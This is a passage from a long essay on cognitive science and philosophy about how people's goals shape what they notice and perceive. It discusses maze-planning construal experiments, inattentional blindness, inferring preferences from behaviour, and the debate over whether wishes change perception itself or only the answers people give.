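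A simpler explanation is that people notice the obstacles they pass. In this first experiment, an obstacle's distance from a person's path predicted awareness better than the theory did, though the theory explained some of the differences that distance could not. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four more mazes with obstacles that affect which route is best but lie far from it. The obstacles vanished as soon as people took their first step, so people had to plan in advance.

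Half of the 156 participants in this version took a recall test. They saw a green obstacle and a yellow one, and had to say which had been in the maze. An increase of one standard deviation in the probability the theory assigned to an obstacle nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer (coefficient 0.648, standard error 0.042). In these mazes, the theory did more to explain people's accuracy, confidence and awareness than distance or any of the other alternatives.

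Two control groups answered the same questions without planning a route. One group looked at the mazes for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route that an original participant had taken. After controlling for these groups' answers, the coefficient for recall accuracy hardly changed, at 0.58, but the coefficient for awareness ratings fell from 0.175 to 0.054. Much of people's reported awareness may therefore come from looking at the maze and moving through it, but planning seems to have a large effect on what they can recall.

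In the last two experiments, the obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them. The theory predicted which ones people would uncover, and a one-standard-deviation increase in its prediction for an obstacle again went with roughly double the odds that people uncovered it. People's aims affected which evidence they gathered, as they did when the cellist knocked on the party wall.

The start, goal and obstacles all changed together between trials, so these experiments don't show what happens if only the goal moves. They do support the theory's account of which obstacles people consider, and the goal matters a great deal in that account.

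### A gap or a false belief

Someone who leaves out obstacle B has a model of the maze in which B's squares are open, although they are blocked in the real maze. The person may falsely believe that the squares are open, or may just not have thought about that corner.

The recall test can't distinguish a person who believed that the corner was empty from a person who had no opinion about it, because both would have to guess between the green and yellow obstacles.

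Credences help distinguish a gap in knowledge from a false belief. Each maze had 121 squares, and its seven obstacles covered four squares each, or 28 in all. Someone who remembers nothing about a corner, but knows how crowded these mazes are, should have a credence of roughly 28/121, or 0.23, that a given square there is blocked. Someone who falsely believes the square is clear would have a credence of 0, or close to it.

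As with the animal's alarm, it also matters what else the person uses the model for. While the maze is on the screen, anyone asked about the corner can look and answer correctly. But suppose the obstacles vanish and the goal then moves to the corner. If the person heads straight through the place where B was, their model functions as a belief that the way is clear. None of the experiments included this test.

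The part of the model that the planner uses may be perfectly accurate. A model without B still gives the right route and number of steps. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) compares construals with the "value equivalent" models that some AI systems learn, which support good plans despite being inaccurate. A construal without B is inaccurate only about places where the planner has no reason to go.

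This doesn't help the planner for whom A was not worth considering, who wrongly expects a quick trip down the alley. A defender of the separation view can point out that this planner could still know that such mistakes are likely, and in which direction. Leaving walls out of a maze can shorten the best route but never lengthen it, so planners who know that they simplify can expect their trips to take longer than planned. How much longer depends on the walls, not on how much they want to arrive.

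### Missing a gorilla

People also overlook things much stranger than a blue obstacle. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when someone misses something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. In the most famous demonstration, published by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, people counted passes in a basketball game while someone in a gorilla suit, or a woman with an umbrella, walked through it. They missed the intruder 46% of the time, according to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*. In an earlier version, by Neisser and Becklen, 79% of people missed the woman with the umbrella.

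Experts also miss things they aren't looking for. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last set. Twenty did not report it. The gorilla had no medical significance, but the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* also covers experiments in which the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large mass in the breast.

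Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid gorillas in fingerprints and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They interpret this as a side effect of skill, because the analysts had learned to filter out whatever doesn't help to match prints.

The evidence that these people did not see the gorilla is usually their answer to a single question, such as whether they noticed anything unusual. People can answer "no" even when they did see something, because they may be unsure of what they saw or worry that a "yes" would suggest they weren't concentrating on the task. If they did not see the gorilla, their beliefs were as good as they could be, since nobody expects a gorilla at a basketball game and they had seen nothing to change their minds.

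Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. An observer's sensitivity is how well they can tell two stimuli apart, and their criterion is how much evidence they require before giving one answer. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, measured both by also asking people who had been shown nothing unusual. In one experiment, 71% of those who had been shown an unexpected object said that they had noticed something, and so did 7.3% of those who had not, after a small statistical correction. The function z converts each percentage into a position on a normal curve, which gives 0.55 for the first and −1.45 for the second:

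- sensitivity: d′ = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.0
- criterion: c = −½ × (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

A criterion of zero would favour neither answer, while a positive one means that people lean towards "no".

Nartker and colleagues ran five experiments on about 25,000 people, each of whom saw only one surprise. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared to the left or right. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the experimenters told these people about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% answered correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Other groups who said they had noticed nothing did better than chance on the line's colour, and so did people who were confident they had noticed nothing.

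Because each person got only one surprise, the experiment can't show whether everyone who said "no" had a faint impression of the line, or whether about 27% of them knew exactly where it was and the rest guessed. Both would produce the same group score.

Either way, a "no" is weaker evidence of ignorance than psychologists have often assumed. The same caution applies to the awareness ratings in the maze experiments, since people may differ in how aware they have to feel before they choose a high number. The recall test is safer because people choose between two obstacles, so a general reluctance to say "I noticed it" doesn't affect the result.

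In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish six cases behind everyday examples of failing to see something, such as overlooking your keys on a messy desk. The important difference for the equal-evidence test is between information a person never took in and information they have but aren't using. If the red line left some trace in a person's mind, their attention to the cross did not completely remove the line from their evidence.

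### Colours that used to pay

A goal can keep affecting what people notice after they have given it up. In an experiment that Anderson, Laurent and Yantis published in 2011, people first searched for a red or green circle among circles of other colours and reported the tilt of a line inside it. *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* explains that one of the two colours usually brought a high payment and the other a low one. Then the payments stopped, and people had to find the odd shape in a display where colour was irrelevant. They were slower when one of the other shapes had a colour that had earned them money.

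In a follow-up, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) used distractors that already stood out. Among equally conspicuous distractors, those in a colour that had brought a large reward slowed people more than those in a colour that had brought a small one. The difference faded over several hundred trials.

Reward may not be the whole explanation. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* reports the objection that people had picked out the rewarded colours throughout training, so they may have been responding out of habit rather than to value. Other researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using the colour of a distractor, which people never had to pick out, to signal how much they could earn. In *Manipulating the reliability of target-color information modulates value-driven attentional capture*,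 Massa, Crotty and colleagues (2024) say the effect depends on what a person has selected in the past, so they classify it as neither goal-directed nor a simple reflex to conspicuous things. *Visual attention*, a recent review, still lists the influence of value among the field's topics of debate.

If the father from the flat viewing reacts the same way, he may keep noticing balcony rails for a while after his child has grown up. Anyone correcting for the influence of their goals would then have to consider their old goals as well as their present ones. The effect in these experiments is a delay, though, not a mistaken belief about the colours or shapes.

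### How to ignore something without thinking about it

An obvious difficulty for the theory of construals is that the planner apparently has to think about obstacle B to find out that it doesn't matter.

Ho and colleagues calculated their predictions by brute force. Seven obstacles allow 2⁷, or 128, construals, and their program planned a route for each one and scored it in the real maze. One of the 128 contains all seven obstacles, so a person who followed this procedure would have to solve the full maze as well as 127 simplified versions, even though the purpose of simplifying is to avoid planning with the full maze. With 20 obstacles there would be more than a million construals. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, regard this as a paradox for any theory in which people choose the best simplification before they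 start to plan. Ho and colleagues say their calculation is not meant to describe how people think, and they leave open how people find good construals.

The difficulty resembles the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. They found that to describe an action in logic, they would have to state both what it changes and everything it leaves alone. For example, painting a block doesn't move it or change the weather. Philosophers later used the name for the more general question of how a mind can find the few facts that matter to a decision without going through all the facts that don't. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to get its battery out of a room with a bomb in it. The bomb goes off while the robot is still deducing consequences of its plan, having just proved that the plan won't change the colour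 of the walls. Its designers build another robot that can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it stays outside the room, working through thousands of irrelevant consequences in order to ignore them.

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke thinks the difficulty is even more basic. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012), he, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards argue that there can't be a theory of which things are relevant, because relevant things have nothing else in common. They argue that science can hope to explain how organisms keep adjusting what they attend to. They compare this to evolution, which produces well-adapted animals although no single set of traits makes an animal fit everywhere. On their account, opposing pressures, such as the pressure to be efficient and the pressure to stay flexible, drive these adjustments.

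Vervaeke and his co-authors also hold that a mind has to select before it can represent anything, since representing a thing means picking out only some of its aspects. Ho's formula starts from a list of seven obstacles, and Vervaeke would ask how the planner arrived at that list. If he is right, a mind never has a neutral description of the facts to apply its goals to. This is a stronger form of Weber's point that reality is inexhaustible, and defenders of the separation view can answer, as Weber did, that a thing can really have an aspect even if somebody picked it out for a purpose.

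People quickly ignore most of what is irrelevant, and they may do this by learning from experience which kinds of thing tend to matter. For example, you can plan a route through your home town using landmarks that have helped you before. Chen and colleagues object that this doesn't easily carry over to an unfamiliar task. People could instead try out a few construals until time runs out, but they would waste effort on the ones they discard.

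Chen and colleagues propose that people build the construal while they plan. In their model, the planner starts with almost nothing in mind and repeats a short cycle:

1. Imagine the next step of the current route.
2. Look at that spot in the maze.
3. If there is an obstacle, add it to the construal and plan a new route.
4. Gradually forget obstacles that have not come up for a while.

The planner never has to judge whether B matters, because it considers B only if an imagined route runs into it. In 40 randomly generated mazes, this method represented fewer obstacles on average than Ho's, and it gave the best overall trade-off under most assumptions about how much effort thinking and remembering take.

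Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho's data and compared their step-by-step model with the best-fitting version of the original theory. The two predicted memory almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The step-by-step model was much better at predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, against 0.65 and 0.74 for the original theory.

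They also designed a task for which the two theories predict opposite results. People had to say which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles, but these made no difference to where it landed. Others made a big difference, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better, although Ho's theory of the best construal predicts that they would ignore the first kind and remember the second. The predictions of Ho's theory correlated with people's memory at −0.65, and those of the step-by-step model at 0.84. The task involved prediction rather than planning, so the result doesn't refute Ho's theory for mazes, but it does suggest that people remember the obstacles they encounter in imagination, whether or not those obstacles matter.

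People planning a route may miss more than the details they can safely ignore. Suppose that two routes look equally short, but one is blocked halfway along. A person who happens to try the open one first will never discover the block, and if asked whether the other route would have worked, they may well say yes. Their goal let them stop before they found out that this answer was wrong, though it didn't make them favour it.

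The step-by-step model answers the regress objection only for fairly simple tasks. The maze stays on the screen, nothing moves by itself, and only nearby obstacles can affect the next step. The instructions also tell people which object to follow and where it has to go. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model would need something more to explain how people decide what to start with in an arbitrary scene, which is the part Dennett and Vervaeke find hardest.

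A commenter on the online essay *Human decision processes are not well factored* draws a much broader conclusion from these limits, arguing that no mind with bounded rationality can cleanly separate its values from its model of the world. To update beliefs on evidence alone, the commenter says, a mind would have to examine every conceivable model, which is physically impossible, so it has to rely on heuristics that mix values with beliefs. It's hard to deny that a mind can't examine every model, but it doesn't follow that every heuristic lets values affect the answer. In the step-by-step model, the goal determines which square the planner looks at, but whether that square is blocked depends on the maze.

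### The driver and the ice

If people's actions depend on both what they want and what they have noticed, it is hard to infer either from their actions alone. For example, a driver who goes straight over a patch of ice may have seen it and not minded the risk, or may never have noticed it.

More observation doesn't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases and oversights. The observer needs to find a pair that produces the person's behaviour. But every reward function is part of some such pair, because it can always be combined with a planner that produces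 this behaviour whatever the person wants.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things worse. Three of the simplest pairs are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and fails at every moment.

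A driver who wants to arrive safely and plans well, apart from overlooking ice, behaves exactly like a driver who wants to crash and plans as badly as possible. The second explanation is hardly more complex than the sensible one, because it only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner.

Part of this argument is not proven. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which depends on the programming language, and they argue only informally that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The basic ambiguity doesn't depend on the choice of language or on that informal argument. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as approximately rational. Since people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, they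 must already share some such assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is a little loose, because what a driver wants is a fact about the driver, just as Hume took a sentiment of disapproval to be a fact about the person judging. The observer is trying to work out what the driver wants, not whether the driver ought to want it. The result does show that goals and beliefs can be separate inside a person even when an outsider who sees only behaviour cannot separate them.

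The outsider can make progress with enough assumptions. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that they know what a driver wants and try to work out what the driver overlooks. Their simplest test is a small grid with a goal worth 100 points. Hitting a traffic cone loses 10 points, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice has no penalty of its own, but a car on ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways, possibly into something else.

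Each simulated driver chooses a construal of the road at the start and then drives as well as possible given that construal. Drivers tend to include the objects that matter, as in Ho's theory, but they also have habits of noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, and someone from southern California may not. If λ stands for the strength of these habits and C for a construal, then

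P(route | λ) = Σ_C P(route | C) × P(C | λ)

The observer doesn't know which construal the driver chose, so the formula sums over all the construals the driver might have chosen. The best estimate of λ is the one that makes the observed routes most probable.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover the habits from 125 routes each. They could estimate the habits for ice and cones well, but not the one for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers took parked cars into account almost regardless of habit, so the habit barely affected their routes. Oversights are therefore easier to detect when they matter less.

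Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for this kind of problem, instead assumes that people see everything and plan well, apart from some randomness, and works out what they want. Banerjee and colleagues gave it 100 routes from a driver who tended to ignore ice, and allowed it to explain them by a liking for driving on ice. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the driver that the method reconstructed mostly avoided one of them, moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In this case, no liking for ice that the method could express reproduced the effects of not noticing it.

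Banerjee and colleagues ran a larger test in a driving simulator, using ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. The 215 drivers were computer programs that followed the same model the method assumes. From about 12 minutes of driving by each one, the researchers could estimate which other vehicles it tended to attend to. The method has not been tested on human drivers, whose habits may not fit that model. It would also have to infer what those drivers want at the same time as what they fail to notice.

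The method begins with the sort of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs, so none of this contradicts them. Simpler ways to find out also depend on such assumptions. A passenger could warn the driver about the ice. If the driver brakes, the passenger will probably conclude that he hadn't noticed it, which assumes that he wants to stay on the road and isn't just being polite. If he carries on, the passenger will probably conclude that he doesn't mind the ice, which assumes that he heard the warning and believed it.

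## Whether wanting something changes how it looks

A driver who overlooks a patch of ice is only missing information, but if wanting a clear road made the ice look like dry tarmac, he would have false information and no obvious reason to doubt it. Psychologists have looked for such effects since the 1940s and still disagree about whether they exist.

### Rich children, poor children and coins

In *Value and Need as Organizing Factors in Perception*, Bruner and Goodman (1947) gave 30 ten-year-olds a wooden box with a small glass screen at one end. A lamp inside cast a circle of light on the screen, and the child could turn a knob to change the circle's size. Twenty children matched the circle to coins from a penny to a half dollar, first from memory and then with each coin in the palm of one hand. The other ten did the same with grey cardboard discs.

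The children made the circle too big for the coins, and the error grew with the value of the coin up to the quarter. They judged the discs much more accurately. Ten of the children in the coin group came from prosperous families and ten from a settlement house in a Boston slum. Bruner and Goodman assumed that poor children need money more, so they predicted that the coins would look bigger to them. When holding a half dollar, the rich children overestimated its size by 17.4%. Going by the figures in *Coin Perception Studies and the Concept of Schemata* (McCurdy, 1956), the poor children overestimated it by a little over 40%, and the average for all twenty was about 30%.

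The results from memory were harder to explain. Without the coins in front of them, the rich children overestimated the half dollar by 34.7%, twice as much as before, while the poor children's estimates came closer to the true sizes. Bruner and Goodman guessed that poverty had weakened the poor children's fantasy life, but said this needed confirmation.

Launor Carter and Kermit Schooler repeated the experiment in 1949 with 48 children. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), report that this follow-up reproduced the effect of value only when the children judged from memory. But according to McCurdy's table, even with the coins in view, the children made the half dollar 33.5 mm across and a disc of nearly the same size 31.9 mm. Both were actually about 30.5 mm.

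The dime is the best test of whether value was responsible, because it is worth more than a penny or a nickel but smaller than either. If value enlarged coins, the children should have overestimated its size. From memory, they made it 16.6 mm wide instead of 17.8 mm, a bigger underestimate than for the penny or the nickel. McCurdy suggests that memory exaggerates the differences between coins, which helps people tell them apart. That would enlarge the half dollar and shrink the dime, regardless of how much a child wanted them.

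Bruner conceded in 1953 that a child's social class does not reliably indicate how much the child wants money. He preferred experiments that gave an object value in the laboratory. In one, children aged three to five turned a crank to get a poker chip, which they could exchange for sweets. After ten days they judged the chip to be bigger than they had at the start, and the effect went away once they could no longer exchange the chips for sweets. But children who got their sweets straight from the crank also began to judge the chip slightly bigger. McCurdy thinks excitement may have made both groups less careful with the apparatus.

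### Seals, donkeys, faces and houses

Interest in the subject faded and then revived around 2000. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Emily Balcetis and David Dunning told people that they would eat something pleasant or unpleasant depending on whether they saw a farm animal or a sea creature. The key drawing can look like either a seal or a donkey, and most people reported the animal linked to the pleasant food. To avoid relying only on what people said, Balcetis and Dunning also tracked people's eyes and timed their reactions to words in related experiments.

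Leong, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing*, blended pictures of faces with pictures of scenes and asked people which was stronger. The participants had a reason to hope for one of the two, and their answers leaned towards it even though accurate answers earned the most money. Brain scans also showed more activity in the parts of visual cortex that respond to the kind of picture they hoped for.

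Leong and colleagues used a standard model of decisions to argue that the participants' perception had changed as well as their answers. The model assumes that people add up evidence from moment to moment until the total reaches one of two boundaries, each of which corresponds to an answer. Wanting one answer could move the starting point closer to its boundary, so that answer needs less evidence. It could also change the rate at which the total moves, as if each moment's evidence looked more favourable. Researchers usually interpret a change in the starting point as a bias in responding and a change in the rate as a change in perception.

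*Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (Wolf, Lappe and Riddell, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that a change in the rate shows a change in perception. A response bias that grows while someone is deciding can look like a change in the rate. Rewards also change the rate in tasks where people only choose which movement to make, and nobody would call that a change in perception.

### Why a changed answer need not be a changed percept

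It is hard to tell from someone's answers whether a wish has changed what they see. Suppose people have to say whether a patch of visual noise contains a faint digit. Each glance gives them an impression whose strength averages 0 when there is no digit and 1 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A neutral observer says "digit" whenever the impression is stronger than 0.5.

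Two other observers want there to be a digit. One is lenient and says "digit" for any impression above 0. The other, who is wishful, keeps the neutral observer's rule, but her hope adds 0.5 to the strength of every impression.

| Observer | Average impression without and with a digit | Says "digit" above | Correct when there is a digit | Wrong when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
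| Lenient | 0 and 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Wishful | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 50% |

All three observers are equally good at telling a digit from plain noise, with a sensitivity of 1. The neutral observer's criterion is 0, while the lenient and wishful observers both have a criterion of −0.5, so they lean towards answering "digit". Only the wishful observer sees anything differently from the neutral one, but no count of their answers could distinguish the wishful observer from the lenient one.

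This difference affects what the observers believe. If digits are present half the time, an observer with an impression of 0.5 should have a credence of 0.5 that a digit is present. The lenient observer can have that credence and still say "digit" because that answer suits her. The wishful observer gets an impression of 1 from the same patch, and her credence will be 0.62 unless she knows how much her hope has added to the impression.

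People do become more lenient towards an answer when it brings a greater reward. Chen, Jimura and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple brain networks contribute to the acquisition of bias in perceptual decision-making*, showed 24 people clouds of dots for a fifth of a second and asked whether the dots were moving up or down. A coloured cross appeared before each cloud. Correct "up" answers earned more points after one colour, and correct "down" answers earned more after the other. The participants weren't told this, but over five runs their answers gradually shifted towards the direction that earned more points. In some clouds the dots had no overall direction, so the evidence favoured neither answer and it made sense to give the one that might earn more points.

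As this bias grew, activity in brain regions that track value became more closely linked to activity in visual areas and in areas that prepare movements. A link between value regions and visual cortex can therefore develop when people are simply learning which answer is rewarded, so it does not show that the dots looked different to them.

### Six pitfalls

Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 that were offered as evidence that thoughts, feelings, desires or abilities change what people see. They argue that none of this evidence is compelling. In their view, desires and beliefs don't change how vision processes its input, though they accept that people can change the input itself, for example by closing their eyes.

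Firestone (2019), in *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”*, lists six mistakes that he thinks account for the apparent evidence:

1. Researchers look for an effect where their theory predicts one, but never check that it is absent where the theory says it should be.
2. They don't separate what people see from what people conclude about it.
3. Participants guess the purpose of the experiment. In one study, people who held a wide rod across their bodies judged a gap to be narrower. The effect disappeared when Firestone told them that the rod was there to help them balance.
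4. The pictures differ in simple ways, such as shading, that would affect anyone's vision.
5. People look at, or attend to, different parts of the scene.
6. The task depends on memory. Hungry people are better at identifying words for food that flash up briefly, but they may just have food on their minds already.

Firestone and Scholl illustrate the first mistake with the painter El Greco, whose human figures are oddly long. People once explained this by saying that an eye defect made him see everything stretched. But he would have seen his canvas stretched too. A painted figure with normal proportions would have looked to him just like the person in front of him, so he would have painted normal figures.

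Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that people who have been thinking about their own unethical actions see the world as darker. In the original study, people rated the brightness of the room with a number. Firestone and Scholl instead had participants choose a matching patch from a row of greys. Suppose that guilty thoughts make everything look 10% darker. A room with a brightness of 60 would look like 54, but so would a grey patch with a brightness of 60, so people should still choose that patch. Participants who had thought about their unethical actions chose a darker one, which a general darkening of what they saw can't explain.

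The test shows that something other than vision can produce the reported effect, which leaves little reason to suppose that vision contributes as well. It doesn't rule out darkening, since any darkening would have cancelled out. The test also wouldn't count against every study. Bruner and Goodman's children adjusted a circle of light, which has no value, so a wish that enlarged only coins would not have cancelled out. The equivalent test would have children match one half dollar with an adjustable image of another.

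Critics have challenged Firestone and Scholl on several grounds. In *The myth of pure perception*, Clore and Proffitt (2016) say several laboratories have produced results that avoid all six mistakes. They defend the idea that a person's energy affects how the layout of the world looks, so that a hill looks steeper to someone who is tired. The psychologist Jessica Witt reached a similar conclusion in 2017 about research on how people's abilities affect what they see.

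Vinson (2017) doubts that vision could be sealed off from the rest of the brain, because signals from later stages of the visual system routinely alter activity in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first receives information from the eyes. Firestone and Scholl accept that such signals exist, but reply that most brain regions do several jobs. Visual cortex is also active when people imagine or remember things, so a signal there may have nothing to do with seeing. In a later response to their critics, they complained of neuroscientific theories that "allow everything but demand nothing".

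Another dispute concerned photographs of a Black face and a white face. They had the same average brightness, but the Black face looked darker, and the psychologists who discovered this thought that viewers' racial categories were responsible. Firestone and Scholl blurred the photographs. Some viewers then said that the two faces were of the same race but still judged the blurred Black face to be darker, which suggests that shading was enough to produce the difference. One of the original researchers replied that about 75% of people can identify the race of the blurred faces if they have to choose. Firestone answered that this doesn't matter so long as the effect appears in people who don't see a difference in race.

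But the viewers who said "same race" may still have seen a difference, just as the people who said they had not noticed the red line in Firestone's later experiments with Nartker may have seen more than they reported.

### Dots that are worth money

Since answers are ambiguous, Wolf and colleagues used eye movements to measure what people see without relying on what they say. When you follow a moving object, your eyes usually move as fast as the object seems to move, even when this differs from its speed across the retina. The eyes should therefore speed up if a wish makes a dot look faster, but not if it affects only the answer.

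Twenty students at the University of Münster watched two dots cross a screen, one after the other, and said which had been faster. One dot moved at 8 degrees of visual angle per second and the other at anything from 4 to 12. At first there was no reward, and the students' eye movements and answers agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95. Then half of the students began to earn 10 cents for correctly saying that the first dot was faster and 1 cent for correctly saying that the second was. For the other half, the rewards were reversed.

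The students' answers shifted towards the high-paying dot by an average of 1.75 degrees per second, on an index that compares the rewarded trials with the earlier ones. The same index for their eye movements was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the money changed what the students said but not what they saw.

This is the best evidence so far on the question, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect on perception. The eye-movement index varied a lot from person to person (standard deviation 1.96). With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, so a perceptual bias half as large as the bias in the answers would fit the data. Wolf and colleagues had calculated from a pilot with two people that three participants would be enough, because the pilot showed a difference between eye movements and answers that was, relative to its variability,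 about ten times as large as the one they eventually found. They also measured eye speed only from 250 to 500 milliseconds after each dot appeared, so they would have missed any later influence. Other researchers have found cases in which eye movements don't match the motion people perceive.

The payments also gave the students a good reason to favor the well-paid dot when unsure. A student who could tell which dot was faster earned the most by answering accurately, but one who couldn't tell could expect 5 cents from naming the well-paid dot and half a cent from naming the other. Much of the shift in the answers may therefore have come from sensible guessing rather than hope. Still, the students could earn the 10 cents only if the well-paid dot really was faster, so they had reason to hope it was, and this hope had no measurable effect on what they saw.

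### Where people look

The other three experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest how wishes could affect perception without changing the way vision works. In one, 60 students moved their eyes towards a disc, which split into an upper and a lower disc before their gaze arrived. Both discs contained visual noise for 307 milliseconds, and either could also contain a digit. The students then said whether there had been a digit in one of the two. Correctly reporting a digit earned them that many points, a correct "no" earned 5, and a mistake lost 5. They knew that one of the discs usually had the high digits, so they had reason to hope for a digit there.

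Participants were slightly better at detecting digits in the valuable disc, with a sensitivity of 0.63 compared with 0.45 in the other, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.050). Their gaze also landed an average of 0.3 degrees closer to the valuable disc. The closer it landed, the better they detected digits there and the worse they did at the other disc. Once Wolf and colleagues allowed for where people were looking, no difference in sensitivity remained. A separate test showed no sign that people had been paying more attention to one location throughout.

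The students were also more inclined to say "digit" for the valuable disc (criterion −0.24, compared with −0.09). The evidence for this difference was weak, and even a clear difference in criterion would not have shown whether the students were lenient or wishful.

The last two experiments used ambiguous pictures like those in the earlier studies: the seal-donkey, a duck-rabbit, a drawing that can be seen as a young woman or an old one, a shape that can be a B or a 13, and blends of faces and houses. Sixteen people pressed buttons to report what they were seeing. Their gaze usually began to shift about 300 milliseconds before they reported a change. This doesn't prove that the shift caused the change, because pressing a button takes time and what they saw may have changed before their gaze did. People also looked in different places depending on which version the experimenters asked them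 to try to see, although nobody had mentioned eye movements.

Wolf and colleagues then controlled where 24 people looked. The face and the house in a blend seemed equally strong when the face made up 43% of the mixture if people had to look between its eyes, and 49% if they had to look at a feature of the house. Where people looked also affected what they saw in three of the four drawings. In the fourth, the seal-donkey drawing from Balcetis and Dunning's experiment, the effect was in the right direction but too small to be reliable. The explanation therefore has the weakest support for the drawing where it would be most useful, because it could help explain that experiment's result.

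None of the four experiments tested the whole explanation at once. People looked closer to the valuable location in the experiment with digits, and where they looked affected what they saw in the experiment with ambiguous pictures. But nobody paid them to see a seal and then checked whether their gaze moved and the seal appeared. Wolf and colleagues suggest that gaze and response biases might also explain the brain scans in earlier studies, but they did not scan anyone themselves.

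They registered their plans in advance only for the experiment with digits. All the participants were students, and the sums were small. People may want a goal in a cup final more than they want 10 cents. Wolf and colleagues also asked participants why they wanted to do well, in case the kind of motivation mattered as well as the amount. The kind made no difference to the results, but 115 of the 120 participants had much the same kind, so there was little variation to test.

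Work from the previous year mostly supports the same conclusion. Riddell, Wolf and Lappe (2025) reported that people's motivation affected how they responded to crowds but not how they perceived them. Kim, Liu and Leong (2025) reported that what people want biases their perceptual decisions even when the outcomes at stake are unpleasant. This is consistent with the finding of Wolf and colleagues, which was also a bias in decisions.

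### Sharper sight and hopeful sight

In an orientation experiment by Schaffner and colleagues, people got better at judging diagonal stripes when diagonals were worth more, and the payoffs appeared to affect early vision. People saw the valuable stripes more precisely but did not see more of them, so the result doesn't contradict Firestone and Scholl, though it may seem to.

The standard way to measure the error in a set of readings keeps the two effects separate:

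average squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose the stain on the bedroom ceiling has a darkness of 10 on some scale. The cellist's impressions of it average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, so her average squared error is 4. If a lot depends on the stain and her eyes adjust, the standard deviation might fall to 1 and the error to 1. Suppose instead that her hopes make the stain look paler, so that her impressions average 8 with a standard deviation of 1. Her error is then 1 + 2², or 5. If she looked 25 times and averaged her impressions, and they varied independently, the error would fall to 0.04 without the bias but only to 4.04 with it.

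When a payoff helps a person see more sharply in one place, she may see less sharply in another. The blur leaves her less certain, but it doesn't favour the answer she wants, and she can allow for it if she knows roughly how large it is. Seeing what she hopes to see threatens accuracy directly, because it biases every look in the same direction and gives her no sign that anything is wrong.

The effect of gaze falls somewhere in between. Someone who wants to see a face looks at the eyes, where the blend looks most like a face. Her vision handles the input correctly, but she has chosen a one-sided sample, as the cellist would if she photographed only the cracks in the flat's walls. The viewer could correct for this if she knew how she had selected the sample, but people seldom keep track of their own eye movements. If she doesn't realise that her hopes affect where she looks, she may treat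 the sample as fair and end up with a biased belief.

### Whether such an experience can justify a belief

The philosopher Susanna Siegel asked what would follow if beliefs or wishes did change how things look. In *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2012), she imagines that Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When Jill sees Jack, her belief makes his face look angry to her. Seeing an angry face is normally a good reason to think someone is angry, but if Jill becomes more confident because of what she sees, she does so without having learned anything about Jack.

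Siegel compares this to gossip. Suppose Jill tells Jack a rumour, he forgets where he heard it, and a few days later he tells it back to her. It would be silly for Jill to treat this as confirmation. In the same way, Siegel argues, the look of Jack's face should not add to Jill's confidence that he is angry. The argument also applies to wishes. If the cellist's desire for the flat makes the stain look old and dry, that look shouldn't reassure her about the roof.

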